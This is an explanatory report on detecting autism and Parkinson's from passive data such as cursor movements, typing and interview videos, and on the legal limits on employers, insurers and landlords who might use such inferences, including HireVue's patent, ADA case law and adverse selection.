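For a young child with developmental problems, an earlier diagnosis can bring earlier help. Megerian and colleagues cite studies that link earlier support for autistic children to better communication and everyday skills. Sohl and colleagues report that doctors using Canvas Dx reached an autism diagnosis in 39 days on average, while the typical wait for a first appointment at nearby specialist centres was 180 days for children under five and 264 days for older children.

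Much of that saving may come from the doctors' training rather than the software. The seven doctors had already trained to diagnose autism themselves, so their patients would have avoided the specialist queue anyway. Canvas Dx replaced an observation test that takes about 20 minutes, and Sohl and colleagues had no comparison group of children whose doctors still used that test.

Screening every toddler could lengthen waits instead. SenseToKnow would flag about 21% of the toddlers in the earlier example, seven times the number who are autistic. Families at the Washington clinic were already waiting more than a year. Perochon and colleagues suggest first referring the children whose app results are most certain and watching the others for clearer signs. This might keep the queue manageable, but some autistic children would wait longer.

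The harm from a false positive depends partly on whether the person has another condition. The FDA warns that a wrong result can lead to unsuitable treatment or delay the right one. But all 15 children with a false positive in the Canvas Dx trial had another developmental or behavioural condition, so a full assessment could still have helped them. For a toddler with no difficulties, a false positive brings months of waiting and worry with no benefit.

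The case for flagging people early is weaker for Parkinson's disease, because existing drugs relieve symptoms but no treatment has yet been shown to slow the disease. If doctors could slow it, there would be good reason to look for it earlier, since people have typically lost 50 to 70% or more of the dopamine-producing cells in the affected part of the brain by the time of diagnosis, according to *Transition dynamics modeling of pre-trained accelerometry representations for time to diagnosis*.

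Even a correct positive result could mean knowing for seven years about a disease whose course nobody can change. Some people would want to know so they could plan their work and finances, while others would rather not. Most people who test positive would never develop the disease but would have the same worry. A normal examination could not fully reassure them, because signs might still appear years later.

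For now, the best use of early detection is in research. Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023) notes that wrist-sensor data could help find participants for trials of drugs meant to protect the brain. Those trials need people in the early stages, and researchers can confirm a positive result with further tests before giving anyone a drug. If one of the drugs works, the case for screening older adults will become much stronger, although screening will still produce just as many false alarms.

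## Could people be screened without knowing it, and has it happened?

Someone who learns from a doctor or a research study that they may develop Parkinson's can decide whom to tell. If an employer or insurer ran a similar model on data it already held, the person screened would not have that choice and might never find out.

### The original warnings

Researchers began to raise this concern soon after the first Microsoft studies of Bing users appeared in 2018. Morris (2020), in *AI and Accessibility*, cited one of those studies as evidence that people can reveal a disability just by using a computer. Morris, who also worked at Microsoft on technology for disabled people, had helped show that a person's Twitter profile and activity can reveal that they are blind. Morris warned that health insurers might refuse to cover people an algorithm had identified as disabled, and that advertisers might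 avoid showing them job advertisements. Those people would have no way of knowing that they had missed the advertisements.

Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, were more concerned about people reusing a helpful tool for another purpose. Software that detects a stutter could pass the recording to a speech-recognition model that copes better with stuttering. But an employer's use of the same detector to judge job applicants, they wrote, "could be discriminatory, unfair and potentially illegal". The employer would not need to change the software, and the same is true of a model that detects tremor or limited eye contact.

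In *Disability, Bias, and AI*, a 2019 report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, Whittaker, Alper and colleagues pointed out that people do not always disclose a disability voluntarily. They cited Allerhand and colleagues' study of Parkinson's and mouse movements as an example. To show why disclosure matters, they described someone who could not buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder.

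There is also evidence that some employers treat applicants worse once they know about a disability. Trewin and colleagues cite a field experiment in which cover letters that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome got 26% fewer positive responses, although neither condition was likely to affect the work. Such employers would have a motive to screen applicants covertly, but the experiment doesn't show that any have done so.

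These were warnings about what could happen, and they came from an overlapping group of people (Morris also contributed to the AI Now report). *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible*, a later opinion column in a computing magazine, sounds more certain. It calls disability "increasingly easy to detect" from data such as mouse movements, possibly before the person has a diagnosis, and warns that others could use this information to deny people housing, jobs or education. For the claim about mouse movements, it cites Youngmann and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Bing users. But no doctor examined the people that study flagged, so the study cannot show that detection is easy.

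### Who already has suitable recordings?

**Websites.** A search engine can collect months of cursor movements from the same person, and the Microsoft studies show that these contain some information about Parkinson's. Most other websites can record a visitor for only a few minutes, and their recordings may be too coarse to show a tremor. A landlord or employer with an online application form would probably have too little data to infer much about any one applicant.

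Some banks use fraud-detection software that learns how each customer types and moves the pointer, so that it can spot an impostor. This requires precise timing, and the records may cover years and be tied to a named person. A fraud-detection firm could therefore look for gradual slowing that might indicate Parkinson's, although a new laptop or a sore wrist could also cause it. But each visit is short, and a customer logging in may type too little for a method like neuroQWERTY to score.

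Workplace monitoring software that logs keystrokes all day would collect more than enough typing to screen employees for Parkinson's disease. The recordings would be as good as those in the home test of neuroQWERTY, but that test misclassified too many people to show reliably whether any one employee has the disease.

**Interview platforms.** HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) reports that the company has hosted more than 40 million video interviews. Applicants usually face a webcam and answer the same questions within a time limit, which makes their recordings easier to compare than most passive data. The recordings may well be clear enough to show signs of either condition. But nobody knows how accurately the existing webcam and home-video models would classify adults who are trying to impress an employer.

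A watch can record walking all day, but a phone misses any steps its owner takes without it. Even good recordings may provide little information about one person, as the step counts from UK Biobank showed.

A security camera can capture stride length and arm swing if it has a clear view of enough steps. It is much worse at measuring small differences in timing. At 25 frames a second, frames are 40 milliseconds apart, more than three times the variation in swing time of the patient in Hausdorff's example.

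Most of these organisations don't know who has been diagnosed, which they would need to know to train their own model or check someone else's. The Microsoft researchers dealt with this by finding people who had typed that they had Parkinson's. An employer might use what staff have disclosed on equality forms or in requests for adjustments. An organisation could also use a general-purpose language model, which would give an answer without any such data.

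### HireVue's patent for detecting disability

HireVue has gone as far as patenting a way to detect disability in job interviews. It applied in August 2018 and received the patent in February 2022, according to Justia's *Patents Assigned to HireVue*. The patent's title, as Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* gives it, is "Detecting disability and ensuring fairness in automated scoring of video interviews". The abstract describes this procedure:

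1. The software sorts past interviewees into those who have a particular disability and those who do not. Whittaker and colleagues' account suggests that the first group would be people who identify as disabled.
2. It looks for features of the recordings that are associated with the disability. These could include patterns of speech, tone of voice and mannerisms.
3. It combines these features into a "digital fingerprint" of how the two groups differ.
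4. It applies the fingerprint to the data of someone without the disability, as if that person had shown the same signs.
5. It works out how this changes the person's job performance score.

Suppose a non-disabled applicant scores 80. The software alters the data to show longer pauses and less eye contact, and the score drops to 65. The applicant's answers and abilities are the same, so the 15-point drop is the scoring model's penalty for those mannerisms. HireVue could then change the model to remove the penalty.

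Whittaker and colleagues describe a further step, in which the software looks for the same patterns in new applicants and adjusts the scores of those it identifies as disabled. The stated aim was to reduce discrimination, but they say there is "no guarantee it will be used this way", especially if employers would profit more from using it differently. They also object that the software would classify applicants without their consent, using methods with no sound scientific basis.

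Their main objection is strong. To add points to the right people's scores, the software must first identify the applicants who seem disabled, and an employer could use the same information to reject them. But the objection applies mainly to adjusting individual scores. The test described in the abstract can run entirely on past interviews, so a company could use it to find and fix a biased model without classifying any new applicants.

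The method might also be inaccurate. If disabled and non-disabled applicants overlap as much as the groups do in gait and home video, a fingerprint could miss many disabled applicants and match many who aren't disabled.

No public evidence establishes that HireVue has used the patented method on real applicants, and companies often patent things they never build. In a statement to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, HireVue said its models had "a single focus", finding the candidates most likely to succeed in a job. This is the company's own account, and it does not rule out a separate tool for detecting disability.

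Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) state in *Surveilling Suitability* that platforms such as HireVue have "automated disability detection features". They add that it is unclear how these work, but suggest that the software probably flags unusual facial expressions or speech. This is weak evidence that HireVue uses such a feature, because their research consisted of interviews and focus groups with 19 disabled people, and they did not examine any hiring software.

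### The end of facial analysis

HireVue scored applicants' facial movements for several years. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained about this to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. According to its complaint, *In re HireVue*, facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, also said the feature "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". EPIC (2021) noted that the announcement came a year after its complaint.

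At the time, HireVue still gave a small weight to pauses and tone of voice. A spokesperson later told South West Londoner that the company had also removed speech features such as tone. If so, HireVue no longer scores most of the signs that a model for Parkinson's or autism would use. But the recordings can still contain those signs, and anyone with access to the videos could look for them with other software.

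The patent was granted almost two years after HireVue dropped facial analysis, so it is not evidence that the company was still scoring faces.

### Three kinds of harm

Deliberate detection, in which someone sets out to learn whether a person has a condition, takes away that person's control over disclosure even if nothing else happens. Several participants in Kameswaran and colleagues' study said they choose carefully when to tell an employer about their disability, and some mention it in an interview to see how the interviewer reacts. If software had already labelled them, they could not make that choice, and they might not know they needed to correct a false assumption.

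A hiring model can also penalise the signs of a condition without anyone trying to detect it. HireVue has said its models compare candidates with people who already do the job at the same company. If few of those people are autistic, the model has little data on how well autistic people do the job, and it may learn to favour the mannerisms of people who aren't autistic. Trewin and colleagues give the example of a highly skilled applicant who loses points for showing little facial expression. Parkinson's can stiffen the face, so a model that gave points for smiling would penalise some people who have it. A timed online test could also penalise someone whose hands move slowly.

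Removing facial analysis does not remove this risk entirely, because conditions can also affect what people say and how they organise an answer. HireVue says on a help page that some answers are so unusual that the algorithm "won't know how to score them", though it expects this to be very rare. In the use that ORCAA (2021) audited for HireVue, the lowest-ranked candidates were rejected on their scores, and only those in the middle went to a human reviewer.

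However, HireVue cites a study in which autistic candidates scored the same as general graduate applicants on its game-based tests. This is reassuring about those games, but it provides little evidence about video interviews, where eye contact and conversation play a larger part.

False labels harm people who do not have the condition. Some of Kameswaran and colleagues' participants worried that software would mistake non-disabled applicants for disabled ones. Trewin and colleagues describe a similar danger in public places, where software might treat the unusual gait of someone with an artificial leg as a sign of a hidden weapon. People may find a false label especially hard to challenge because they have no reason to suspect that anyone thinks they have the condition.

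One system can cause all of these harms, but they call for different remedies. A ban on detecting disability would not stop a model from penalising people for a stiff face. Making a detector more accurate would reduce false labels but make deliberate discrimination more effective.

### Why poor accuracy does not protect people

It might seem that models this unreliable are too poor to be dangerous. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants, 2% of whom are autistic, with a model that has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%:

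| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 flagged applicants, or 7.5%, are autistic. This would be a serious problem for a clinic, which would have to assess 196 people unnecessarily. An employer could reject everyone flagged without assessing them. It could probably still fill its vacancies from the remaining 788 applicants, and it would never learn which flags were wrong.

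The model would still discriminate effectively against autistic applicants. It would reject 80% of them and 20% of the others, reducing the share of autistic people in the applicant pool from 2% to about 0.5%.

Now suppose the model is useless and flags 20% of people whether or not they are autistic. It would reject four autistic applicants and 196 others. Autistic people would be no worse off than anyone else, but 200 people would lose their chance of a job for no reason. A more accurate model would reject fewer people who are not autistic and more of those who are, so this use is harmful at any level of accuracy.

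The 80% figures may be too high, because Kim and colleagues' home-video model had a lower specificity even though its comparison group had no developmental problems. Some flagged job applicants might have ADHD, social anxiety or a poor internet connection.

### What has actually happened

Youngmann and colleagues' study of Bing users is the clearest documented case of screening people who had not asked for it. The researchers did not try to identify anyone, and nothing suggests that the results affected anyone's job or insurance. But the study shows that a company can apply a screening model to a very large number of people using data it already has.

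There is no publicly documented case of an employer, insurer or landlord using someone's movements, typing or video to infer Parkinson's or autism and then acting on the result. The insurance denials and hidden job advertisements that Morris described remain fears for this kind of data. The life insurance case in the AI Now report involved a known condition, not one that software had inferred.

There is better evidence that systems penalise the effects of a disability without detecting the disability itself. Whittaker and colleagues cite research on disabled people who do small paid tasks online through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The platforms used speed to weed out spammers, and rejected some of these workers for being slower than average. Others lost work because they could not pass the tests that websites use to block bots.

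Two complaints allege something similar in hiring. In one, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained to the FTC in 2024 on behalf of an autistic, biracial applicant about tests from Aon, a large supplier of hiring assessments. *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* (Kornilov, 2025) reports the allegation that the tests measure general traits such as "liveliness" and "positivity", which may have little to do with the job and can unfairly screen out disabled people. Kornilov argues that a personality test can work as a hidden test for autism if its questions resemble diagnostic criteria, for example by asking whether someone prefers to work alone. This is plausible, but the complaint does not prove that it kept the applicant from getting a job.

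The other complaint concerns a Deaf, Indigenous woman who sought a promotion at the software company Intuit and received feedback telling her to "practice active listening". The ACLU filed charges against Intuit and HireVue in March 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* (2025). According to ASE's *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*, both companies reject the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use an AI-backed assessment in this case. If HireVue is right, the complaint is not evidence about automated scoring.

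At least one published claim of harm has turned out to be unfounded. Kornilov's article originally said that HireVue had dropped facial analysis after research showed that it systematically penalised autistic people. The publisher has since corrected the article, adding that there is no evidence that the analysis did this. Trewin and colleagues' argument that such a system could penalise autistic people still stands.

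The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that covert screening is rare. As Whittaker and colleagues point out, proving discrimination usually requires comparing the results of many candidates. The employer has those results but little reason to share them, and a rejected applicant sees only their own. A participant in Kameswaran and colleagues' study filed a complaint after an ordinary interview because she believed her disability had affected the outcome. An applicant rejected by software may have no remark or awkward reaction to complain about.

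There are also reasons to doubt that covert screening is common. An employer who wants to avoid disabled applicants has easier methods, such as rejecting people with gaps in their employment history. Buying a detector would also involve a supplier and leave contracts and records that a court might see. General-purpose language models weaken that deterrent, because a recruiter could upload an interview and ask whether the applicant seems autistic without buying a detector or telling anyone else.

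## What limits employers' use of such inferences?

Employers tend to lose interest in applicants once they know about a disability, so even a correct guess by software could keep someone from getting a job. The best American evidence is the experiment that Trewin and colleagues cited, which Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2015) reported in *The Disability Employment Puzzle*. They applied for 6,016 advertised accounting jobs on behalf of invented, well-qualified men. A third of the cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury, a third mentioned Asperger's syndrome (an older diagnosis that is now part of autism) and a third mentioned no disability. Disclosing a disability led to 26% fewer positive responses.

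Employers showed interest in 4.87% of the applicants who disclosed a disability and 6.58% of those who did not. The gap was almost the same for Asperger's (1.64 percentage points) as for a spinal cord injury (1.78). "Interest" included requests for more documents and suggestions to apply for another job. For interview requests alone, the gap was 0.28 points, which could easily be chance. Some employers probably never read the cover letter that disclosed the disability, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

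Most of the gap came from private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which are too small for the main federal disability law to cover. This may mean that the law works, although small companies differ from large ones in other ways. The results for Asperger's are less reassuring, because the largest gap in overall interest was among private employers with at least 500 employees, all of which the law covers.

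### What disabled applicants say about AI interviews

Kameswaran and colleagues held five focus groups with 11 disabled people and interviewed another eight. Nine of the 19 had been through an AI hiring interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions and software helps assess them. One of them expected the software to "dock me points for those autistic traits", such as avoiding eye contact.

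Some participants hid their disabilities in interviews by rehearsing answers and controlling their gestures and tone, which they found exhausting. Others missed being able to ask what a question meant, which recorded interviews did not allow. Asking was an essential adjustment for one participant, whose condition sometimes makes questions hard to understand.

The researchers showed participants a HireVue marketing video and told them such systems measure facial expressions and voices. HireVue says it stopped scoring faces in 2020, so participants may have been reacting in part to a feature the company no longer uses. The study helps explain why disabled people distrust these interviews, but it cannot show how often the software treats them unfairly.

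### What the Americans with Disabilities Act allows at each stage

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to private employers with at least 15 employees. An employer that rejects a qualified applicant because a model flagged autism or Parkinson's is discriminating on the basis of disability, however it got the information. Because this is hard to prove, the ADA also restricts what employers may find out, and when:

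1. Before making a job offer, an employer may not give applicants a medical examination or ask whether they have a disability. It may ask whether they can do the tasks the job involves.
2. After a conditional offer, it may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same type of job has to take one. It must keep the results confidential, and it may not withdraw the offer because of a disability unless the reason is job-related and necessary to the business.
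3. Once someone has started work, any medical examination must itself be job-related and necessary to the business. Voluntary health programmes are an exception.

Application forms and video interviews usually come before an offer, when the rules are strictest. An employer that searched its staff's keystrokes for signs of Parkinson's would need a job-related reason, such as good evidence that a particular employee could no longer do the job safely.

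### Is the software giving a medical examination?

In 2000, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, issued guidance defining a medical examination as a test that seeks information about someone's impairments or health. The EEOC listed several factors for employers to consider when deciding whether a test meets this definition, and said one can be enough. The factors are who gives and interprets the test, whether it is meant to reveal an impairment, whether it is invasive, whether it measures how someone performs a task or how their body responds to it, and whether it normally involves a medical setting or equipment.

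If an employer ran a Parkinson's detector on job applicants' cursor movements as they filled in a form, a court would probably call it a medical examination. Most of the factors suggest that it is not one, because it involves no doctor, clinic or medical device. But the detector's only purpose is to reveal an impairment, and counting tremor-like movements is closer to measuring the body than to measuring performance. The same reasoning applies to a model built to identify autism from an interview video.

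The employer might argue that it examined nobody and only analysed data it already had, and this could succeed because the ban was written for tests that people know they are taking. However, the ADA also prohibits inquiries about disability, and under EEOC guidance these include questions to other people, such as a relative or colleague. Uploading an interview to a language model and asking whether the applicant seems autistic looks much like such a question.

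The closest precedent is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2005. Rent-A-Center made employees who wanted management jobs take a test with 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. Employees whose results strayed too far from the company's ideal could not be promoted, and three brothers who worked there sued.

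The court ruled that Rent-A-Center's test was a medical examination, although no psychologist interpreted the answers and the company used a scoring method meant for choosing staff. Rent-A-Center argued that it was measuring personality rather than health. But the test was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and using it was likely to keep people with mental disorders out of management, whatever the company meant to measure.

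By the same reasoning, an employer could not make an autism detector lawful by calling its output an "engagement score". A good motive might not make it lawful either, which would be a problem for anyone using HireVue's patented method on new applicants. But *Karraker* is weaker support for a claim about software that wasn't built to detect a condition, such as a model that has learned to score people higher if they smile. In its 2022 guidance on hiring software, the EEOC said that a personality question about optimism is not a disability inquiry just because people with some mental health conditions might answer it differently.

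### Tests that screen out disabled people

A hiring test can violate the ADA even if it is not a medical examination. Employers may not use a test that screens out or tends to screen out disabled people unless it is job-related and necessary to the business. Applicants do not have to prove that the employer meant to exclude anyone. The rule protects individuals as well as groups, so an applicant may be able to win without statistics about other disabled people.

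Suppose an online test gives points for speed with a mouse, and a man with Parkinson's fails because his hand moves slowly. The employer might be able to justify the test if the job is controlling machinery with a mouse, but probably not if it is drafting contracts. The ADA also requires employers to give tests in a way that measures the intended skill rather than an applicant's impaired hand movements or speech. If the test was meant to measure reasoning, he could ask for more time or a different format.

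An employer that scored eye contact in interview videos would have to show that the job requires it. That would be easier to show for a sales job than for a programming job, but even for sales, the employer would need evidence that eye contact with a webcam predicts success with customers.

### People the software gets wrong

In the earlier example of 1,000 job applicants, 196 of the 212 people the model flagged as autistic were not. The ADA protects them too if the employer rejects them because it believes they have an impairment. Since Congress amended the law in 2008, they have not had to show that the employer thought the impairment was serious, although the law excludes minor conditions that last six months or less.

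This protection works best when a recruiter has seen an applicant labelled "autistic". It may not help if the software produced only a low "communication" score and nobody at the company connected that score with a disability, because the applicant would struggle to show that the employer believed anything about their health.

Several federal appeals courts have allowed people without a disability to sue over a medical examination that an employer should not have given before a job offer.

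### Predictions of future disability

People who are healthy now but might become ill have the weakest protection. Brown (2026) warns in *Predictive Health Discrimination* that employers can use AI to identify the workers most likely to develop a disability, and that federal and state laws offer "scant protection" against discrimination based on such predictions. Employers have a financial motive because healthier workers can lower insurance costs.

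The federal appeals court that decided *Karraker* exposed this gap in 2019, in *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway*. The railway had refused to hire a man because his obesity put him at high risk of conditions that could suddenly incapacitate him, such as sleep apnoea and heart disease. The court ruled for the railway because the company had not believed that he already had any of these conditions, and the ADA does not cover someone whom an employer only expects to develop one.

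This gap matters for Parkinson's because the UK Biobank studies found differences in movement years before diagnosis. If a model classifies an applicant as having Parkinson's, an employer who acts on that result is acting on a perceived impairment, and the ADA applies. If the model instead predicts a high risk of Parkinson's within seven years, the employer could rely on the argument that won in *Shell*, even though both results could come from the same model and data. Autism raises this problem less because it is present from early childhood.

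The ban on medical examinations before a job offer still helps, because it applies whether or not the applicant is disabled. Brown is most concerned about people already at work, whose employers may collect health data for years. Congress has closed part of the gap by barring employers from using genetic tests and family medical history in hiring or firing decisions, but that law does not cover predictions based on how someone walks or types.

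### Complaints and lawsuits over hiring tests

No court has yet decided whether a modern hiring test unlawfully disadvantages autistic people, although the Aon dispute has now reached court. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) argues that Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, measures traits too close to those of autism. Aon also uses the test as a basis for its video interviewing tool. According to the Daily Dot, the applicant remembered the test including statements about avoiding large groups and having difficulty reading people's faces.

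Aon told Legal Dive that its assessments follow EEOC guidelines and that employers use them alongside other checks.

The applicant had also filed a charge with the EEOC in November 2023. The agency dismissed it and gave him permission to sue, but the dismissal is not a finding that the tests are fair. In December 2025 he filed a class action in Illinois against Aon and MarketStar, the company that had turned him down. The *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025) makes the same kind of argument as *Karraker*, that the tests amount to a medical examination before a job offer.

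So far, he has little evidence that the tests kept him from getting the job. He says he took them in February 2023 and his interviews went well, but he heard nothing after the end of that month. He infers that his scores affected the decision. According to the complaint, Aon has never studied how the tests affect autistic applicants, so he has no figures showing that they do worse. If the case continues, the companies may have to hand over data that would settle the question.

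In October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a Criteria Corporation test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. ACLU (2026) says the test closely resembles those clinicians use to diagnose autism. So far this is only an allegation, but if it is right, the comparison with *Karraker* is stronger here than in the Aon case, because Emotify resembles a diagnostic test and not only a list of traits.

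In the largest case, applicants allege that Workday's software, which screens candidates for many employers, discriminates by race, age and disability. In March 2026 a federal judge allowed claims of disparate impact (harm to a protected group from an apparently neutral practice) to continue, but told the applicants they could rewrite their disability claims, according to *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (Law360, 2026). The disability claims seem to have been the weaker part of the case. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported another ruling against the company in June. In July, the judge refused to allow an immediate appeal over the age claim while the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

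Some applicants have sued under laws unrelated to disability. Massachusetts bans lie detectors in hiring, and in February 2026 a judge let a job seeker sue Amazon for allegedly using one in its online assessment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026). A similar claim might work against software that judges honesty from an applicant's face or voice. Three applicants who had sued HireVue under Illinois's biometric privacy law dropped their case in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026).

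### Federal guidance and state laws

The federal government has become less active in this area. The EEOC removed its 2022 guidance on hiring software from its website in January 2025. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) calls this an attack on a basic civil rights protection.

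Neither step changed the ADA. The law itself prohibits tests that screen out disabled people, and applicants can still sue. But applicants now have less help from the agency that would otherwise investigate for them, and employers have less official advice on how to comply.

States have added their own rules, and California's are the most relevant to these methods. Since October 2025, its regulations have warned that software measuring dexterity or reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, with a similar warning about software that analyses tone of voice or facial expressions. They also state that an automated test or game that is likely to reveal a disability can be a medical inquiry. This would make it harder for an employer in California to argue that analysing cursor movements is not a medical inquiry.

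Since 2020, Illinois employers that want to use AI to analyse applicants' video interviews have had to tell the applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent. An employer that secretly searched the videos for signs of autism would break this law, but the law sets no penalty. Since January 2026 Illinois has also banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, including on disabled people. Colorado passed a broader law on automated decisions in 2024, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

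New York City requires yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but the audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject every autistic applicant and still pass. This gives the companies selling these tools little reason to address effects on disabled people. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Law360 that the companies tend to "completely ignore" those effects.

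### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers employers of any size. With some exceptions, it bans them from asking about an applicant's health before offering a job. An employer that analysed a recording without asking the applicant anything might claim that the ban does not apply. But an applicant rejected because of what the analysis found could still sue for discrimination.

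British law also offers more protection against some predictions. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled for a police officer with mild hearing loss after another force refused her transfer because it feared her hearing would get worse. Someone an employer believed to have early Parkinson's could make a similar argument. It would be harder for someone with no symptoms, because the officer already had some hearing loss.

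EU countries must ban both deliberate disability discrimination at work and neutral-looking practices that put disabled people at a disadvantage. They must also make employers provide reasonable adjustments. Data-protection law and the EU's AI Act separately limit how employers can collect and analyse the data.

### Why secrecy makes enforcement hard

The people in these cases knew they had taken a test. The Karraker brothers had answered hundreds of odd questions, and the Aon applicant remembered some of the statements years later. If a website analysed someone's cursor movements in the background, that person might not know they had been tested.

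Applicants who do know about a test may not realise that it could disadvantage them. According to the ACLU, Aon tells candidates in its guide that there is "no possibility of bias" in its online assessments. The ACLU argues that this claim makes disabled people less likely to ask for an alternative. People who ask for one usually have to reveal that they have a disability, which many of them were trying to avoid.

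A rejected applicant also usually has only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge with the EEOC. Someone who learns about the screening from a news report two years later may be too late, although courts sometimes extend the deadline.

Hiring results from a single employer rarely reveal unfair treatment. Suppose a company hires one applicant in 20 and four of its applicants are autistic. Even if it treats everyone fairly, there is about an 81% chance that it will reject all four. An outsider would need results from many more autistic applicants to see a pattern. Companies that sell tests to many employers could combine their data. But the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) says it is unknown whether Aon or its customers have checked how gridChallenge, one of Aon's tests, affects disabled people.

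In *Meister* (2012), the EU's highest court ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to see information about the person who got the job, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence of discrimination. Once there is enough evidence, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. This preserves the evidence, but applicants still need some reason to suspect that they should ask for it.

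## What limits insurers' and landlords' use of them?

An American employer may not ask about an applicant's health before offering a job, but a life insurer may ask for a full medical history and a blood sample. How an insurer may use a prediction of Parkinson's depends mostly on the kind of insurance it sells. Landlords are in much the same position as employers, because they have no general legal right to consider a tenant's health.

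### Which insurers may consider health

| Insurance that Americans buy for themselves | May the insurer refuse people or charge them more because of their health? |
|---|---|
| Health | No, for most policies |
| Medigap, which pays some of the costs that Medicare leaves to patients | In most states, yes, after an initial six-month window |
| Life | Generally yes |
| Disability, which replaces the income of people who cannot work | Generally yes |
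| Long-term care, which pays for help with tasks such as washing and dressing | Generally yes |

The Affordable Care Act already bans the refusals Morris feared from health insurers, at least for most policies. Since 2014, insurers selling to individuals and small employers have had to accept everyone who applies during the sign-up period. They may vary the price only by age, location, tobacco use and the number of people covered. Short-term plans can still turn people away. Most people who develop Parkinson's are old enough for Medicare, the public insurance for people 65 and over, so Medigap, the private insurance that supplements it, matters more for them.

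The Americans with Disabilities Act largely leaves the rules for life, disability and long-term care insurance to the states. Most states let insurers treat people differently because of their health if evidence about expected costs supports it.

Life and long-term care insurers would gain most from predicting Parkinson's because their contracts can last for decades. A life insurer usually fixes the premium at the start and cannot raise it if the customer later becomes ill. Long-term care insurers probably have the most at stake, because people can live with Parkinson's for many years and often come to need daily help. Many people buy this insurance in their fifties or sixties, before the disease would usually show.

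A prediction is valuable to an insurer when applicants don't know they have the condition, but adds little if they already have a diagnosis, because application forms ask about it and people who lie can lose their cover. An autism model is less useful to an insurer than a Parkinson's model, because autism does not begin in later life and affects claims much less predictably.

### A model can be wrong about most people and still be profitable

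An insurer only needs to know what a group will cost on average. In the earlier example, a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity flagged 590 of 10,000 older adults, of whom 95 had Parkinson's. If each case added $100,000 to the expected claims on a policy, the flagged people would cost an extra $16,100 each on average, and the others an extra $53. The insurer could cover its costs by charging all 590 the higher price, even though 495 of them did not have Parkinson's.

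The extra cost per flagged person would drop to about $3,750 at the accuracy that the webcam test PARK reached in people's homes. The true figure is probably lower still, because an insurer would be looking for people with much fainter signs than PARK's already diagnosed participants.

A life insurer can often defend a higher price by showing that its Parkinson's detector works well, but an employer cannot use that defense for rejecting someone for having the disease. An insurer with an unproven detector would have trouble justifying the price to a regulator who asked for evidence.

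### Why the genetic discrimination law does not apply

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 would not prevent insurers or landlords from using these detection methods. It stops employers from using genetic tests and also covers health insurers, but not life, disability or long-term care insurers.

The Act also protects only genetic information, which means the results of genetic tests on a person or their relatives, their use of genetic services, and their family's medical history. It defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes. A recording of someone walking is not genetic information under this definition, even if an inherited mutation causes the way they walk.

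Some states restrict insurers' use of genetic test results but not of gait measurements. Since 2020, Florida has barred life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results to refuse cover or set prices. A life insurer there cannot charge a healthy person more for a mutation in LRRK2, a gene linked to Parkinson's, but the same law does not stop it from charging more for a shorter stride.

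### The insurers' argument

Insurers say they need information about risk because of adverse selection, the tendency of people who expect to make a claim to buy more insurance. Suppose 1,000 people aged 60 are considering a policy that pays $100,000 if they later need long-term care. Of these, 900 have a 5% chance of needing it, and the other 100, who have early signs of a disease, have a 40% chance.

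1. The insurer cannot tell the groups apart. It expects 45 claims from the 900 and 40 from the 100, which would cost $8.5 million, so it has to charge everyone $8,500 to break even.
2. The buyers do know which group they are in. People at low risk can expect to get back only $5,000 on average, and 300 of them decide not to buy. The remaining 700 people will make 70 claims, so the break-even price rises to $10,000.
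3. At that price, another 300 people at low risk drop out. The remaining 400 will make 55 claims, and the price rises to $13,750.

If the insurer had the same information as its customers, it could charge low-risk customers $5,000 and high-risk customers $40,000, and the low-risk customers would have no reason to leave.

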